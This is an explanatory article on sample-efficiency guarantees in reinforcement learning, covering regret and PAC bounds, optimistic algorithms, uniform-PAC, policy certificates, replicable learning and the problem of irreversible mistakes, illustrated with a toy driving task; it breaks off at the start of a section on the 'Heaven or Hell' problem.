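# Sample-efficient reinforcement learning and the safety of autonomous systems

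## What a sample-efficiency theorem says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. The system, called an agent or a learner, observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new situation. Over many repetitions, it should learn to choose the actions that bring the most total reward. In the classical theory of sequential decisions, the designer knows in advance how the environment responds to each action, but a reinforcement learner has to estimate this from its own experience. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that this makes the planning problem partly statistical.

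Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as settings where collecting data is expensive, slow or high-stakes. Researchers therefore study sample efficiency, which concerns how much experience a learner needs. A theorem in this field states that, for a given class of environments, a particular algorithm will very probably find behaviour close to the best possible after a certain number of trials. Whether this is a reason to rely on an autonomous car or robot depends on how the theorem defines "trial", "close" and "best possible".

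### A small driving task

As an example, a car learns to drive a short stretch of two-lane road. Its situation, or state, consists of its position (25 segments of road), its lane (2), its speed (5 levels) and the gap to the vehicle ahead (4 levels, the lowest being contact). That makes 25 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 possible states. Every half second the car takes one of five actions: brake hard, ease off, hold speed, accelerate or change lane. An attempt lasts 50 steps, or 25 seconds. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, close to 1 for steady progress at a safe distance and lower for crawling or tailgating. After a collision the car stands still and receives 0 at each step until the attempt ends. The traffic lights run on a clock that starts with the attempt, so the same action in the same state can have different consequences at step 10 and at step 40.

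The driving task is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of S states, a set of A actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, the action and, in this version, the step. The learner doesn't know the probabilities at the start. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the number of steps in an episode is the horizon, H. In the driving task, S = 1,000, A = 5 and H = 50.

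A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value from a given state is the expected total reward from there to the end of the episode. Because value is an average over random outcomes, a policy with a value of 46 from the start may collect 46 in every episode, or 50 in 92% of episodes and nothing in the other 8%.

The best values satisfy a relation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. Write Vₕ(s) for the best value obtainable from state s at step h, and Qₕ(s, a) for the best value obtainable when the first action is a. Then

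Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′), and Vₕ(s) = the largest Qₕ(s, a) over all actions a,

where r is the reward, P the probability of landing in the next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. In words, an action is worth what it pays now plus the average worth of where it leads. Suppose the car is close behind another vehicle with two steps to go. Holding speed pays 1 now, but in four cases out of ten it ends in a collision, and otherwise the last step pays 1 again: 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. Braking pays only 0.7 now and then a certain 1, which makes 1.7. Braking is the better action although its immediate reward is lower. Anyone who has the table of probabilities can begin at the last step, where no future remains, and work backwards through all 50 steps to an exactly optimal policy. No learning is involved. The whole difficulty lies in not having the table.

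### Regret and PAC

Theorists keep score of a learner in two main ways. Regret is the total reward lost during learning in comparison with the best policy:

Regret(K) = the sum, over episodes 1 to K, of (best value − value of the policy used in that episode).

If the best policy is worth 47 and the car drives an early episode with a policy worth 30, that episode adds 17 to the regret. If a learner never improves, its regret grows in proportion to K, the number of episodes. A good learner's regret grows only like the square root of K, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

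The other measure is PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives two definitions. Under the first, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, only a bounded number of its episodes are worse than optimal by more than ε. The learner never stops, and the bad episodes can occur at any time. A stronger version, uniform-PAC, bounds the number for every ε at once. Under the second definition, the algorithm stops at some point and returns a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is within ε of the best. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a car trained under this definition would finish training with a policy at most half a point short of the best in at least 95 per cent of training runs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) argues that practitioners need a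 PAC guarantee where mistakes have serious consequences, since regret measures performance only on average.

The two scores are closely related. If regret over K episodes is small, most of the K policies used were good, so a policy drawn at random from them will be good on average. A bound on regret therefore gives a number of episodes, and the best-known count comes from this argument.

### Optimism

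A learner that estimates probabilities from the data so far and always follows the policy that looks best can fail early and permanently. If a car's first two lane changes happen to go badly, its estimate for lane changing stays low, and it never collects the data that would correct that estimate. Adding a few random actions helps less than one might expect. If the car can reach a useful part of the road only through one exact sequence of twenty actions, and it picks each action at random from five, its chance of getting there is about one in 95 trillion per attempt. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) note in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that such undirected exploration may take exponentially long.

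Their solution, an algorithm called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), uses an old idea in the field, "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The algorithm repeats the following cycle.

1. Count. For every state and action, the algorithm keeps the number of times N it has taken that action there, and how often each next state followed.
2. Estimate the model. Dividing the second count by the first gives estimated probabilities. If the car has accelerated 40 times in some state and hit the vehicle ahead 10 times, the estimate for a collision is 25 per cent.
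3. Add a bonus. Each action receives an extra amount that shrinks as its count grows. In the simplest version the bonus is c · H · L / √N, where c is a constant and L a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem and on δ. Four times as many visits halve it. An action with no visits at all gets the highest value possible, H.
4. Plan. The algorithm works backwards through the Bellman equation with the estimated probabilities, as if the bonus were real reward, and cuts off any value above the possible maximum.
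5. Act. For one episode the car takes, in each state, the action whose optimistic value is highest.
6. Update. The new transitions go into the counts, and the cycle starts again.

The size of the bonus comes from standard inequalities on how far the average of N samples can stray from the true mean. Azar and his co-authors set it just large enough that, with high probability, the optimistic value of a state never falls below its true best value. This limits how much the car can lose by picking the action with the highest optimistic value. If the action really is that good, the car loses nothing. Otherwise, the gap between the optimistic value and what the policy actually earns must come from estimation error and bonuses along the route. Each visit shrinks both, so the car can't keep losing the same amount by repeating the same mistake.

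Planning matters as much as the bonus because the Bellman equation carries value backwards. A bonus on an unvisited stretch of road raises the value of every state that leads there, so the car will drive twenty steps to reach it. The rule also applies to dangerous actions. Accelerating towards a nearby vehicle starts with the same maximum value as every other action, and the car repeats it until the counts bring the value down.

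The square root in the regret comes from adding up the bonuses. For an action that the car has taken N times, the bonuses sum to something proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is at most 2√N. When T steps are spread over SA pairs of state and action, the total is at most 2√(SAT). Including the factor H · L from the bonus gives a regret of H√(SAT), up to constants and logarithms, which is the leading term that Azar and colleagues prove for the simple version. Their better version replaces the factor H with the observed variance of the values at the next state, which gives actions with predictable results a small bonus early and reduces the regret by a factor of √H.

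### The rate, and the 2.5 billion episodes

The 2017 result guarantees the best possible regret only after an enormous initial number of episodes, which theorists call the burn-in cost. Asymptotic optimality can therefore mean very little when the number of episodes is limited. When the probabilities may differ from step to step, UCBVI's burn-in is on the order of S³AH³ episodes, which is 625 trillion for the driving task. Other algorithms have higher burn-in costs. UCB-Adv, a 2020 method that does without an explicit model of the environment, becomes optimal after S⁶A⁴H²⁷ episodes, a 67-digit number for the same task.

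Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the burn-in in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. They analysed a modified form of an algorithm called MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation), which is optimistic in the same way as UCBVI but recomputes its plan less often. It rebuilds its estimate for a state, action and step only when the count for that combination reaches a power of two, and it uses only the latest batch of data. Each estimate therefore changes at most about 31 times over 2.5 billion episodes. Updating this rarely helps with the proof. In online learning the estimates determine which data the learner collects, and the data determine the estimates, so ordinary statistics for independent samples do not apply, but with few updates this dependence becomes manageable. Up to constants and logarithms, regret is at most the smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK for every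 K from the first episode onwards, where HK is the most that any learner can lose in K episodes.

Divide by K to get the average loss per episode, √(SAH³/K). Require this to be at most ε, and solve:

K ≈ SAH³ / ε².

For the driving task with ε = 0.5, out of a possible 50, this rate gives 1,000 × 5 × 125,000 / 0.25 = 2.5 billion episodes. At 25 seconds each, they would take nearly two thousand years of uninterrupted driving. Chi and colleagues still present the rate as settled for finite episodic problems in 2025. They describe the online question as not fully settled for problems without episodes, where a fixed discount makes later rewards count for less.

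The formula is the product of SAH and (H/ε)². There are 1,000 × 5 × 50 = 250,000 combinations of state, action and step, and in the worst case the learner has to examine each of them separately. An episode's total reward can lie anywhere between 0 and 50, so estimating its mean to within 0.5 takes on the order of (50/0.5)² = 10,000 observations. Multiplying the two numbers gives the 2.5 billion. Doubling the number of states or actions doubles the count, and halving the error quadruples it. Doubling the horizon multiplies the count by eight if ε stays at 0.5, but only by two if ε stays at one per cent of the maximum total reward. The number of states causes the most trouble in practice, because each new variable multiplies it. For example, adding one more vehicle with four possible gaps raises S from 1,000 to 4,000.

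Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra samples. The lower bound described below depends on δ through log(1/δ), so reducing the risk of failure from 5 per cent to one in a million makes that factor less than five times as large.

### Worst case and lower bound

A rate like this is called "worst case" because it holds for every MDP of the given size, including the hardest. A matching lower bound means that for any algorithm, there is an MDP of that size on which it needs about that many episodes, so no algorithm can improve the rate without further assumptions about the environment.

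Domingues and colleagues construct the hard MDP. The agent starts in a waiting state and may stay there for a while. When it leaves, it walks down a branching tree to a leaf and takes an action there. A coin toss then sends it either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or to a bad state, which gives none. The odds are even except at one leaf, for one action, at one step, where the good state is slightly more likely. Nothing the agent sees on the way indicates which combination of leaf, action and step this is. Each episode tests one combination out of a number proportional to HSA and returns one noisy bit, so the agent has to try all of them many times, as if looking for the one slot machine in a row that pays out slightly more often than the rest.

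On a real road, what the car learns about braking at one spot tells it a good deal about braking ten metres further on, but the theorem for finite MDPs makes no use of that. Zhang and colleagues remark that algorithms often do far better in practice than worst-case guarantees suggest, and they prove sharper bounds for easier cases. If the environment is nearly deterministic, the main term in the regret almost vanishes and leaves one of order SAH². For the driving task, that is a total of 12.5 million points of lost reward after 2.5 billion episodes, against 1.25 billion in the worst case. If the traffic lights are removed, so that the same action in the same state has the same odds at every step, the lower bound by Domingues and his co-authors grows with H² instead of H³, and the figure for the driving task falls from 2.5 billion episodes to 50 million.

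In the worst case, a learner needs so many samples because noise makes it hard to tell a good action from a slightly worse one. Zhang's group notes that the sample size would be of the same order even if the learner didn't have to reach each state before studying it, and instead had an ideal simulator that could be set to any state and show the result of any action.

The figure of 2.5 billion also omits constants and logarithms, which make a large difference. Domingues et al. prove that the hardest MDP requires at least H³SA/(3456 ε²) · log(1/δ) episodes on average, which is roughly 2.2 million for a problem the size of the driving task with δ = 0.05. The guarantee for MVP contains the fifth power of a logarithm, and solving it for K with the driving task's numbers gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ episodes, before a further constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The proven lower and upper bounds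 for the same task are therefore more than eleven orders of magnitude apart, with 2.5 billion somewhere between them. The theory does firmly establish how the required number of episodes grows with S, A, H and 1/ε.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, examined how the constants affect learning in practice. The original proof for the simple version of UCBVI uses a bonus with c = 7. For the driving task, with K at 2.5 billion, that bonus stays above 50, the largest total reward possible in an episode, until the car has taken the same action in the same state about 73,000 times. Until then, the estimate is uninformative. Their tighter proof allows c = 2, which reduces the number to about 7,250. They then ran several algorithms on randomly generated tasks with three states, three actions and 5 or 10 steps. MVP, which has the better guarantee, had a regret curve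 that began to flatten only in the runs of a million episodes. UCBVI with the variance-based bonus did far better in every setting. On RiverSwim, a standard test with five states in which a swimmer has to keep going against a current, MVP's curve did not flatten over the episodes they ran, while the tighter constants roughly halved UCBVI's regret. These are toy problems, and the experimenters had an interest in showing that their own version of UCBVI did well. Still, a million episodes is a lot for a task with three states, and the original UCBVI also beat MVP, so an algorithm with a better guarantee can learn more slowly.

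### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee depends on conditions that are unrealistic for driving. One is that the world resets. Each episode ends after 50 steps, and a new one starts from a state drawn from a fixed distribution. A car wrecked in episode 12 is intact at the start of episode 13, and the collision has lost it at most 50 points. Without resets, one bad action could be an irreversible mistake, meaning that no later behaviour recovers the lost reward.

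In these theorems, rewards come from outside the learner, and the rule that generates them never changes. Azar's group and Drago's both assume that the learner knows the reward for every state and action. In the theorem for MVP, the learner has to estimate rewards from samples, but the samples come from a fixed distribution. The reward the car receives is, by definition, the measure of good driving.

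The environment is also assumed to be fixed. Its probabilities may vary from step to step within an episode, as they do with the traffic lights, but they are the same in episode 1, in episode 2,500,000,000 and on the road where the finished policy will drive. The theorem therefore does not cover what happens if other drivers change their habits or it starts to snow.

Finally, the theorem assumes that someone has already drawn up the list of states. The learner always sees exactly which of the 1,000 states it is in, and that state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A driver hidden behind a lorry breaks this condition. Such cases call for a more general model, the partially observable MDP, in which the learner receives only observations that depend on the true state. Belomestny and colleagues describe this model but set it aside for nearly all of their survey. Camera images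 raise a different problem, because there are far too many possible images to treat each one as a separate state. Theories of learning with features replace S with a measure of the features' complexity, and they assume that suitable features are available.

People disagree about where safety should come from, largely because they disagree about how far these conditions can be relied on. One view is that bounds on learning errors are a basis for safety, because engineers can build on a proven limit on how often a system goes wrong. Another is that trial and error is unsafe wherever mistakes are permanent, however few of them a theorem allows. A third is that designers should enforce safety outside the learner, through limits or a separate component that overrides dangerous actions whatever the policy has learned. A fourth is that large-scale training and testing is the practical route, with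 confidence based more on measured performance than on proof.

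## The view that bounds on learning errors are a basis for safety

People who want proofs about the learner itself point out that nobody can test a learning system in every situation it will meet, and that patients or passengers may depend on it while it is still learning. A proof covers every environment of a stated kind, including those no tester thought of, and it covers the learning period as well as the finished policy. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, make this case for health care, education and customer service, where users are not experts and can't be expected to retune an algorithm for each new problem. They also criticise their own field's two usual guarantees, regret and PAC, for permitting behaviour that no hospital would accept.

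### What regret and PAC allow

Regret is a sum, so a bound on it limits only the total. In the driving task, the worst-case rate allows a total loss of 1.25 billion points over 2.5 billion episodes. The car could lose half a point in every episode, or lose all 50 points in 25 million episodes and drive perfectly in the rest. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where doctors would want to distinguish frequent minor side effects from rare severe complications. A regret bound does not separate the two if their total losses are equal.

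A learner with the best possible regret may also never stop making errors, because that regret still grows with the number of episodes. Suppose a car follows the best policy except in episodes 2,500, 10,000, 22,500 and so on, where it crashes at once and loses at most 50 points. Its regret after K episodes never exceeds √K, which is excellent by the standards of the theory. But it crashes about a thousand times in 2.5 billion episodes and never stops crashing. Dann and colleagues use a learner of this type to prove that a regret bound implies no finite PAC bound. In their medical example, an algorithm with optimal regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

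A PAC guarantee does not restrict losses smaller than ε. With ε = 0.5, the car may lose 0.25 points in every episode for as long as it drives. Many PAC algorithms behave like this because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. The designer has to choose ε in advance, and more driving does not reduce it.

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can provide both guarantees if the regret bound is on expected regret, even in a problem with one state, one step and two actions, known as a two-armed bandit. Their argument can be illustrated with a clinic that chooses between an old and a new drug for one patient after another. The old drug works for 55 per cent of patients. The new one works for 50 per cent in world A and 60 per cent in world B, and the clinic doesn't know which world it is in.

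1. Suppose that in world A the learner has a 95 per cent chance of giving the new drug to at most 20 patients in all. A finite PAC bound requires some such limit, since in world A every use of the new drug is an error.
2. The worlds differ only in how the new drug performs. A success is more likely in B than in A, and a failure is 0.8 times as likely (40 per cent against 50). Any record with at most 20 results for the new drug is therefore at least 0.8²⁰ times as likely in B as in A, which is about 1.15 per cent.
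3. So in world B, too, the learner gives up on the new drug after at most 20 patients, with a probability of at least 0.95 × 1.15 per cent, or about 1.1 per cent.
4. When that happens, every later patient gets the worse drug, at a cost of five cures per hundred patients. Because this has a fixed probability above zero, the expected regret in world B grows in proportion to the number of patients.
5. To avoid this, the learner would have to keep trying the new drug in world A without end. Each trial there is an error of 0.05, so no finite number limits the errors, and the PAC bound fails for any ε below 0.05.

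If the limit is 100 patients instead of 20, the probability in step 3 falls to about two in ten billion. No finite limit reduces it to zero, so the theorem still holds, but the conflict is much milder in practice than "impossible" suggests. A designer has to choose between experimenting forever and accepting a small chance of permanently settling on the wrong drug.

### Uniform-PAC

Dann and colleagues accept the small chance of permanent failure and ask for more in every other case. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if

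P(for every ε > 0 at once, N(ε) ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ))) ≥ 1 − δ,

where N(ε) is the number of episodes, over an endless run, whose policy is worse than the best by more than ε, and F is a polynomial.

If F is 10,000/ε², at most a million episodes may lose more than 0.1 points, at most 10,000 may lose more than 1, and at most 6 may lose more than 40. The larger the loss, the fewer episodes may exceed it, which a regret bound could not ensure. For any ε, losses above it occur only finitely often, so the loss per episode shrinks to zero and the policies converge to the best. The algorithm is also PAC at every ε, and for an F of this form its regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes. These guarantees hold with probability 1 − δ. In the remaining runs the learner may stay with the worse drug forever, which is why the two-armed argument does not rule out uniform-PAC.

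Existing algorithms did not meet the new standard because of how they measured uncertainty. An optimistic learner drops an action once the top of its confidence interval falls below the value of a better action. In algorithms such as UCBVI, the width of the interval is proportional to √(log T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action and T is the number of episodes so far. After the learner drops an action, n stays fixed while T keeps growing, so the interval slowly widens until the action looks promising again. The learner therefore returns to every bad action infinitely often. The intervals in older PAC algorithms, by contrast, hold only for a limited number of episodes, and in an endless run the true value would eventually fall outside them.

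The solution is an interval that depends only on the action's own count and holds for all counts at once. One simple way to get it is to allow a failure probability of δ/n² at the n-th observation, up to a constant. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the learner can afford infinitely many of them. Dann and colleagues use something tighter, the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the average of n random samples strays over an endless run. Their algorithm, UBEV (upper bounding the expected next state value), works with the width

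φ = √((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n).

The term ln ln n widens the interval so that it holds at all times. The widening is very small, because the term grows only from 1.9 to 3.0 as n goes from a thousand to a billion. No interval valid at all times can shrink faster.

With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constants and logarithms, UBEV runs at most

(SAH⁴/ε²) · min(1 + εS²A, S)

episodes that lose more than ε, for all ε together. When ε is below 1/(S²A), this is within a factor H of the lower bound. In the driving task, that means an ε below one five-millionth of a point. At ε = 0.5 the formula gives 125 trillion episodes, 50,000 times the 2.5 billion of the best known rate for an ordinary guarantee. So the stronger promise came, at least in 2017, with a much weaker number. The algorithm itself was no slower for it. On randomly generated problems with 3 actions, 10 steps and between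 5 and 200 states, UBEV learned markedly faster than a version of UCBVI that differed from it essentially only in the width of the intervals.

### A certificate before each episode

A Uniform-PAC bound limits the number of bad episodes but doesn't show when they will occur, and a doctor about to treat a patient wants to know how the algorithm will perform for that patient. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) point out that a learner's performance often drops sharply in the middle of training, for instance when it starts to explore a new part of the problem, and that existing algorithms give no warning. They propose that before every episode the algorithm should output its policy with two certificates: an interval that contains the policy's expected return, and an upper limit on how far that return can fall short of the best possible. If the certificates are not good enough,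 the doctor can choose the treatment instead. Similarly, a company with an automated call centre could lower its price for a call whose quality it can't guarantee.

The definition also limits the size of the certificates, because otherwise an algorithm could satisfy it by always issuing a certificate equal to the maximum possible loss. The stronger form of the definition bounds the number of certificates above ε, for every ε. Since the true loss never exceeds the certificate, an algorithm that meets this condition is also uniform-PAC.

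Optimistic algorithms already do half the work, because they compute an upper estimate of every value. ORLC (optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates) computes a lower estimate alongside it. Working backwards from the last step, it sets

- upper value = estimated reward + average upper value of the next states + margin
- lower value = estimated reward + average lower value of the next states − margin

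and keeps both between zero and the largest possible total. The policy takes the action with the highest upper value, and the state inherits both numbers from that action. With high probability, the best possible return is no higher than the upper value of the starting state, and the policy's own return is no lower than the lower value. The difference between the two is the certificate.

The proof for the lower value cannot use a standard confidence interval for a fixed policy, because the policy comes from the same data as the estimates. Dann and colleagues instead build the interval around the values of the optimal policy, which do not depend on the data, and subtract an allowance for the difference between the optimal policy and the current one.

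In the earlier example, the car is close behind another vehicle with two steps to go. The true value of holding speed is 1.6, and the true value of braking is 1.7. The learner has braked here 90 times and always reached a safe gap. It has held speed 10 times and collided 4 times. It estimates that the last step is worth between 0.8 and 1 from a safe gap, and the step is worth 0 after a collision. Suppose the margin for braking is 0.1. Holding speed has a ninth as many visits, so its margin is three times as large.

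| Action | Reward now | Estimated chance of a safe gap | Margin | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.40 | 0.7 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.80 |
| Hold speed | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 + 0.48 − 0.3 = 1.18 | 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.90 |

The learner chooses to hold speed because that action has the higher upper value, 1.90. It issues a certificate of 1.90 − 1.18 = 0.72, so a supervisor who tolerates at most 0.5 takes over, although the true loss is only 0.1. If the supervisor instead lets the car hold speed another 80 times, with 32 more collisions, the margin falls to 0.1 and the upper value for holding speed falls to 1.70. The learner now chooses to brake, and even if nothing else has changed, its certificate is 1.80 − 1.40 = 0.40, which the supervisor accepts.

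The lower values also speed up learning. An optimistic algorithm has to allow for the error in its upper estimates, and the distance between the upper and lower values measures that error directly. Earlier proofs had to bound it indirectly and more loosely. For problems whose probabilities are the same at every step, ORLC issues certificates above ε in at most about SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε episodes. When ε is very small, the first term dominates and matches the lower bound.

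Dann and colleagues tested certificates in simulation. One experiment imitated a call centre during a regional outage, when customers with unusual problems suddenly start to call. The task had 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, and its rewards depended on ten numerical features of the customer. Four of these features were rare for the first two million episodes and then became common. When they did, both the policy's true loss and the certificates jumped. The correlation between the two over the whole run was 0.94, although the algorithm had no access to the true loss.

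In another run, of eight million episodes with one step each, the correlation was 0.88. The experimenters also looked at what would happen in this run if a person stepped in whenever the certificate exceeded 0.2. The policy was that bad in a little over 42 per cent of those cases, so more than half of the alarms would have been false. Missed alarms are ruled out except with probability δ. In a third test, with a hundred actions and no customer data, the certificates rose when the learner went back to try a poor action. A monitor that only checks whether the customer looks unfamiliar would have missed this. These are small artificial problems in which the theory's assumptions hold exactly, so the results show that certificates can be informative but give little indication of how often they would be in a real call centre.

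### The same policy twice

A certificate describes only one training run. If a company retrains its system on fresh data, the new policy may earn the same average reward but behave differently, and tests of the old policy no longer apply. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, argue that safety-critical uses need identical policies, because differences too small to show in the reward can still cause drastic failures. In the definition they use, an algorithm is ρ-replicable if two runs in the same environment, with separate data but the same internal random numbers, return exactly the same policy with probability at least 1 − ρ.

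The basic technique is to round estimates using shared random numbers. Suppose two runs estimate the same quantity as 0.62 and 0.63. Both round to a grid with cells 0.2 wide, and the shared random numbers set the grid's position. The rounded values agree unless a grid line falls between 0.62 and 0.63, which has a probability of 0.01/0.2, or 5 per cent. Halving that risk with the same grid requires estimates twice as close together, which takes four times as much data. This is why the sample counts contain the factor 1/ρ².

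Exploration makes replication harder, since two runs wander into different parts of the environment. The best earlier method for finite problems needed a number of samples that grew like S⁷A⁷. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, reduce this to

S²A / (ρ²ε²),

times a polynomial in H and log(1/δ). With the 1,000 states and 5 actions of the driving task, S⁷A⁷ is a 26-digit number and S²A is 5 million. Their algorithm does not try to make the exploration itself repeatable. It runs an ordinary explorer many times, estimates how often each state comes out as important and reachable, and rounds those frequencies with shared randomness, so that both runs end up with the same list of states. It then chooses the actions for all the listed states jointly, which takes fewer samples than making each choice replicable separately.

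Ignoring the horizon, replicable learning needs about S/ρ² times as much data as ordinary learning. For the driving task with ρ = 0.05, that is a factor of 400,000. Hopkins and colleagues prove that every replicable algorithm that learns from episodes needs a number of samples that grows with the square of S, so much of this increase is unavoidable. Their main algorithm takes too long to compute, and a practical variant needs about S times as much data as the main one.

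Eaton and colleagues extend replicability to problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Their guarantee for learning with exploration requires on the order of d⁵⁶H⁶²/(ε⁴⁴ρ²) episodes, which is too many to be useful in practice, since ten features alone contribute a factor of 10⁵⁶. Their experiments needed far less data than the formula suggests. On recorded data from CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, runs arrived at identical weights using a fraction of the data set.

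They also tried the idea on neural networks that play two Atari games, where no proof applies. Rounding the networks' value estimates made 15 separately trained players choose the same moves more often. In Breakout, however, rounding alone led them to choose the same bad moves, and their scores were low. Adding regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small, restored the scores and preserved the agreement. Replicability lets an audit of one policy apply to the next, but it is not evidence that the policy is good.

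### Beyond a finite list of states

UBEV, ORLC and the algorithm by Hopkins's group all count states one at a time. Dann and colleagues took a first step beyond such counting in 2019 with the algorithm behind the call-centre experiment, where the rewards and probabilities of a finite problem depend linearly on customer data. They bounded the sum of its certificates, but also proved that it can't satisfy the stronger condition, because in some problems it issues wide certificates infinitely often. In their example, two types of customer alternate, and a different action is right for each. Whenever the learner correctly uses an action on one type, the formula widens the interval for that action on the other type, until the learner tries it there again. The log T in UCBVI has the same defect.

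*Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) presents algorithms with the first uniform-PAC guarantees for problems with linear features. The number of episodes that lose more than ε is at most about d³H⁵/ε², which doesn't depend on the number of states. With ten features (d = 10) and the horizon and accuracy of the driving task, the bound is still 1.25 trillion episodes.

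*Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) extends these guarantees to nonlinear models. The eluder dimension of a set of candidate functions is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each new input is still unpredictable, meaning that two candidates can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs and yet differ clearly on the new one. For linear functions it is about the number of features. The algorithm sorts its observations into levels according to how uncertain its predictions were when it made them, and keeps a separate set of plausible functions for each level. Its bound is about H³ · d_K · d_E / ε², where d_E is the eluder dimension and d_K measures how many distinguishable functions the set contains. With d_K and d_E both equal to 10, the bound for the driving task's horizon and accuracy is 50 million episodes.

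This requires the designer to supply a family of models that contains the true one. Steier warns that the comparable condition in much of this work, Bellman completeness, can rarely be checked in practice. Bellman completeness means that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the chosen class yields another function in the class. His survey lists an open problem, which is to find uniform-PAC guarantees for over-parameterised models under conditions that data could confirm. Such models have more adjustable parameters than data points, as large neural networks often do. The survey also recommends using the 2019 certificates to decide deployment, so that a policy goes into use only once its certificate falls below the tolerated loss. The certificates paper left continuous states, and algorithms that learn without an explicit model, to future work.

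### Objections to relying on certificates

A certificate is valid only if the environment meets the theory's assumptions. The call-centre experiment changed how often each type of customer called, which the theory allows, but kept the rule connecting customers to rewards the same. If that rule changed, or if snow altered how a car brakes, the old observations would still count towards n, and the intervals would remain narrow around values that are no longer true. The certificate would still look reassuring, so it would not alert a supervisor to the change.

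The width of the certificates is a more immediate problem. For the driving task without its traffic lights, the bound for ORLC allows certificates above 0.5 in about 1.25 trillion episodes, or roughly a million years of driving. This is a worst-case figure, and real certificates could shrink much sooner, but the margins in the algorithm are also large. In the simple published form, with δ = 0.05, the margin for one action in one state exceeds 50, the largest possible total reward in an episode, until the car has taken that action there about 30 million times. A refined form with the same guarantee reduces this to at most about 50,000 times. Until then, the certificate may rule nothing out.

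Defenders can reply that even a wide certificate accurately shows the supervisor that nobody yet has grounds for trusting the policy, whereas a system without certificates would go ahead. This is a fair point, and it suggests that certificates are more useful for holding a learner back than for approving it.

Certificates also concern only expected reward, so a policy with a certified loss of 0.4 can still cause a rare collision. Dann and colleagues acknowledge this and leave certificates for the low end of the distribution of returns to future work. A certificate of zero means only that no policy would do better, which can be true even when a patient's best available treatment usually fails. In that case, the doctor needs the interval for the return itself.

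Intervening can also keep the learner from improving. In the worked example, a supervisor who refuses every certificate above 0.5 brakes whenever the learner proposes to hold speed. The learner then collects more data on braking and none on holding speed, so the upper value of holding stays at 1.90. Even after it has learned the exact value of the last step, it proposes to hold speed every time with a certificate of 0.60, so the supervisor keeps braking. Dann and colleagues say that their method does not restrict exploration and only exposes its effects, so that people can decide whether to intervene. Here, allowing the learner to hold speed leads to 32 more collisions, but if the supervisor always refuses, the learner can't improve at this point on the road unless the missing data come from somewhere else.

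## The view that trial and error is unsafe where mistakes are permanent

In the braking example, the learner has 32 more collisions as it improves. The theory can treat these as recoverable losses because every episode begins with an intact car. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that a real vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, and that nearly all of learning theory assumes it can.

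Resets are the most visible form of this assumption. Other results do without episodes but require a communicating MDP, in which every state can be reached from every other, so a car in a ditch can always get out. Less obviously, some results define regret relative to the best policy from the learner's current position, which leaves out the loss it suffered by getting there. A car stuck in a ditch then incurs no further regret as long as it acts optimally from there.

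Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state after which the agent's regret grows in proportion to time whatever it does. Algorithms that have low regret in the forgiving sense across a wide enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Kosoy considers this unacceptable for a spaceship or a surgical robot, unless a simulator reproduces the physical world accurately enough for training. Plaut and his co-authors doubt that laboratory training is enough for very general agents, because they will meet new situations once in use.

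Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that assuming every mistake is recoverable is more dangerous than the usual simplifying assumptions in theory, which often do little harm. For example, an algorithm that assumes bell-shaped noise usually does only slightly worse on real noise. But if an algorithm treats every mistake as recoverable, it may fail catastrophically because it disregards that possibility.

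### Heaven or Hell

The simplest case has two actions. One leads to a permanent state of high reward and the other to a permanent state of low reward. In a second possible world, the outcomes are reversed. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

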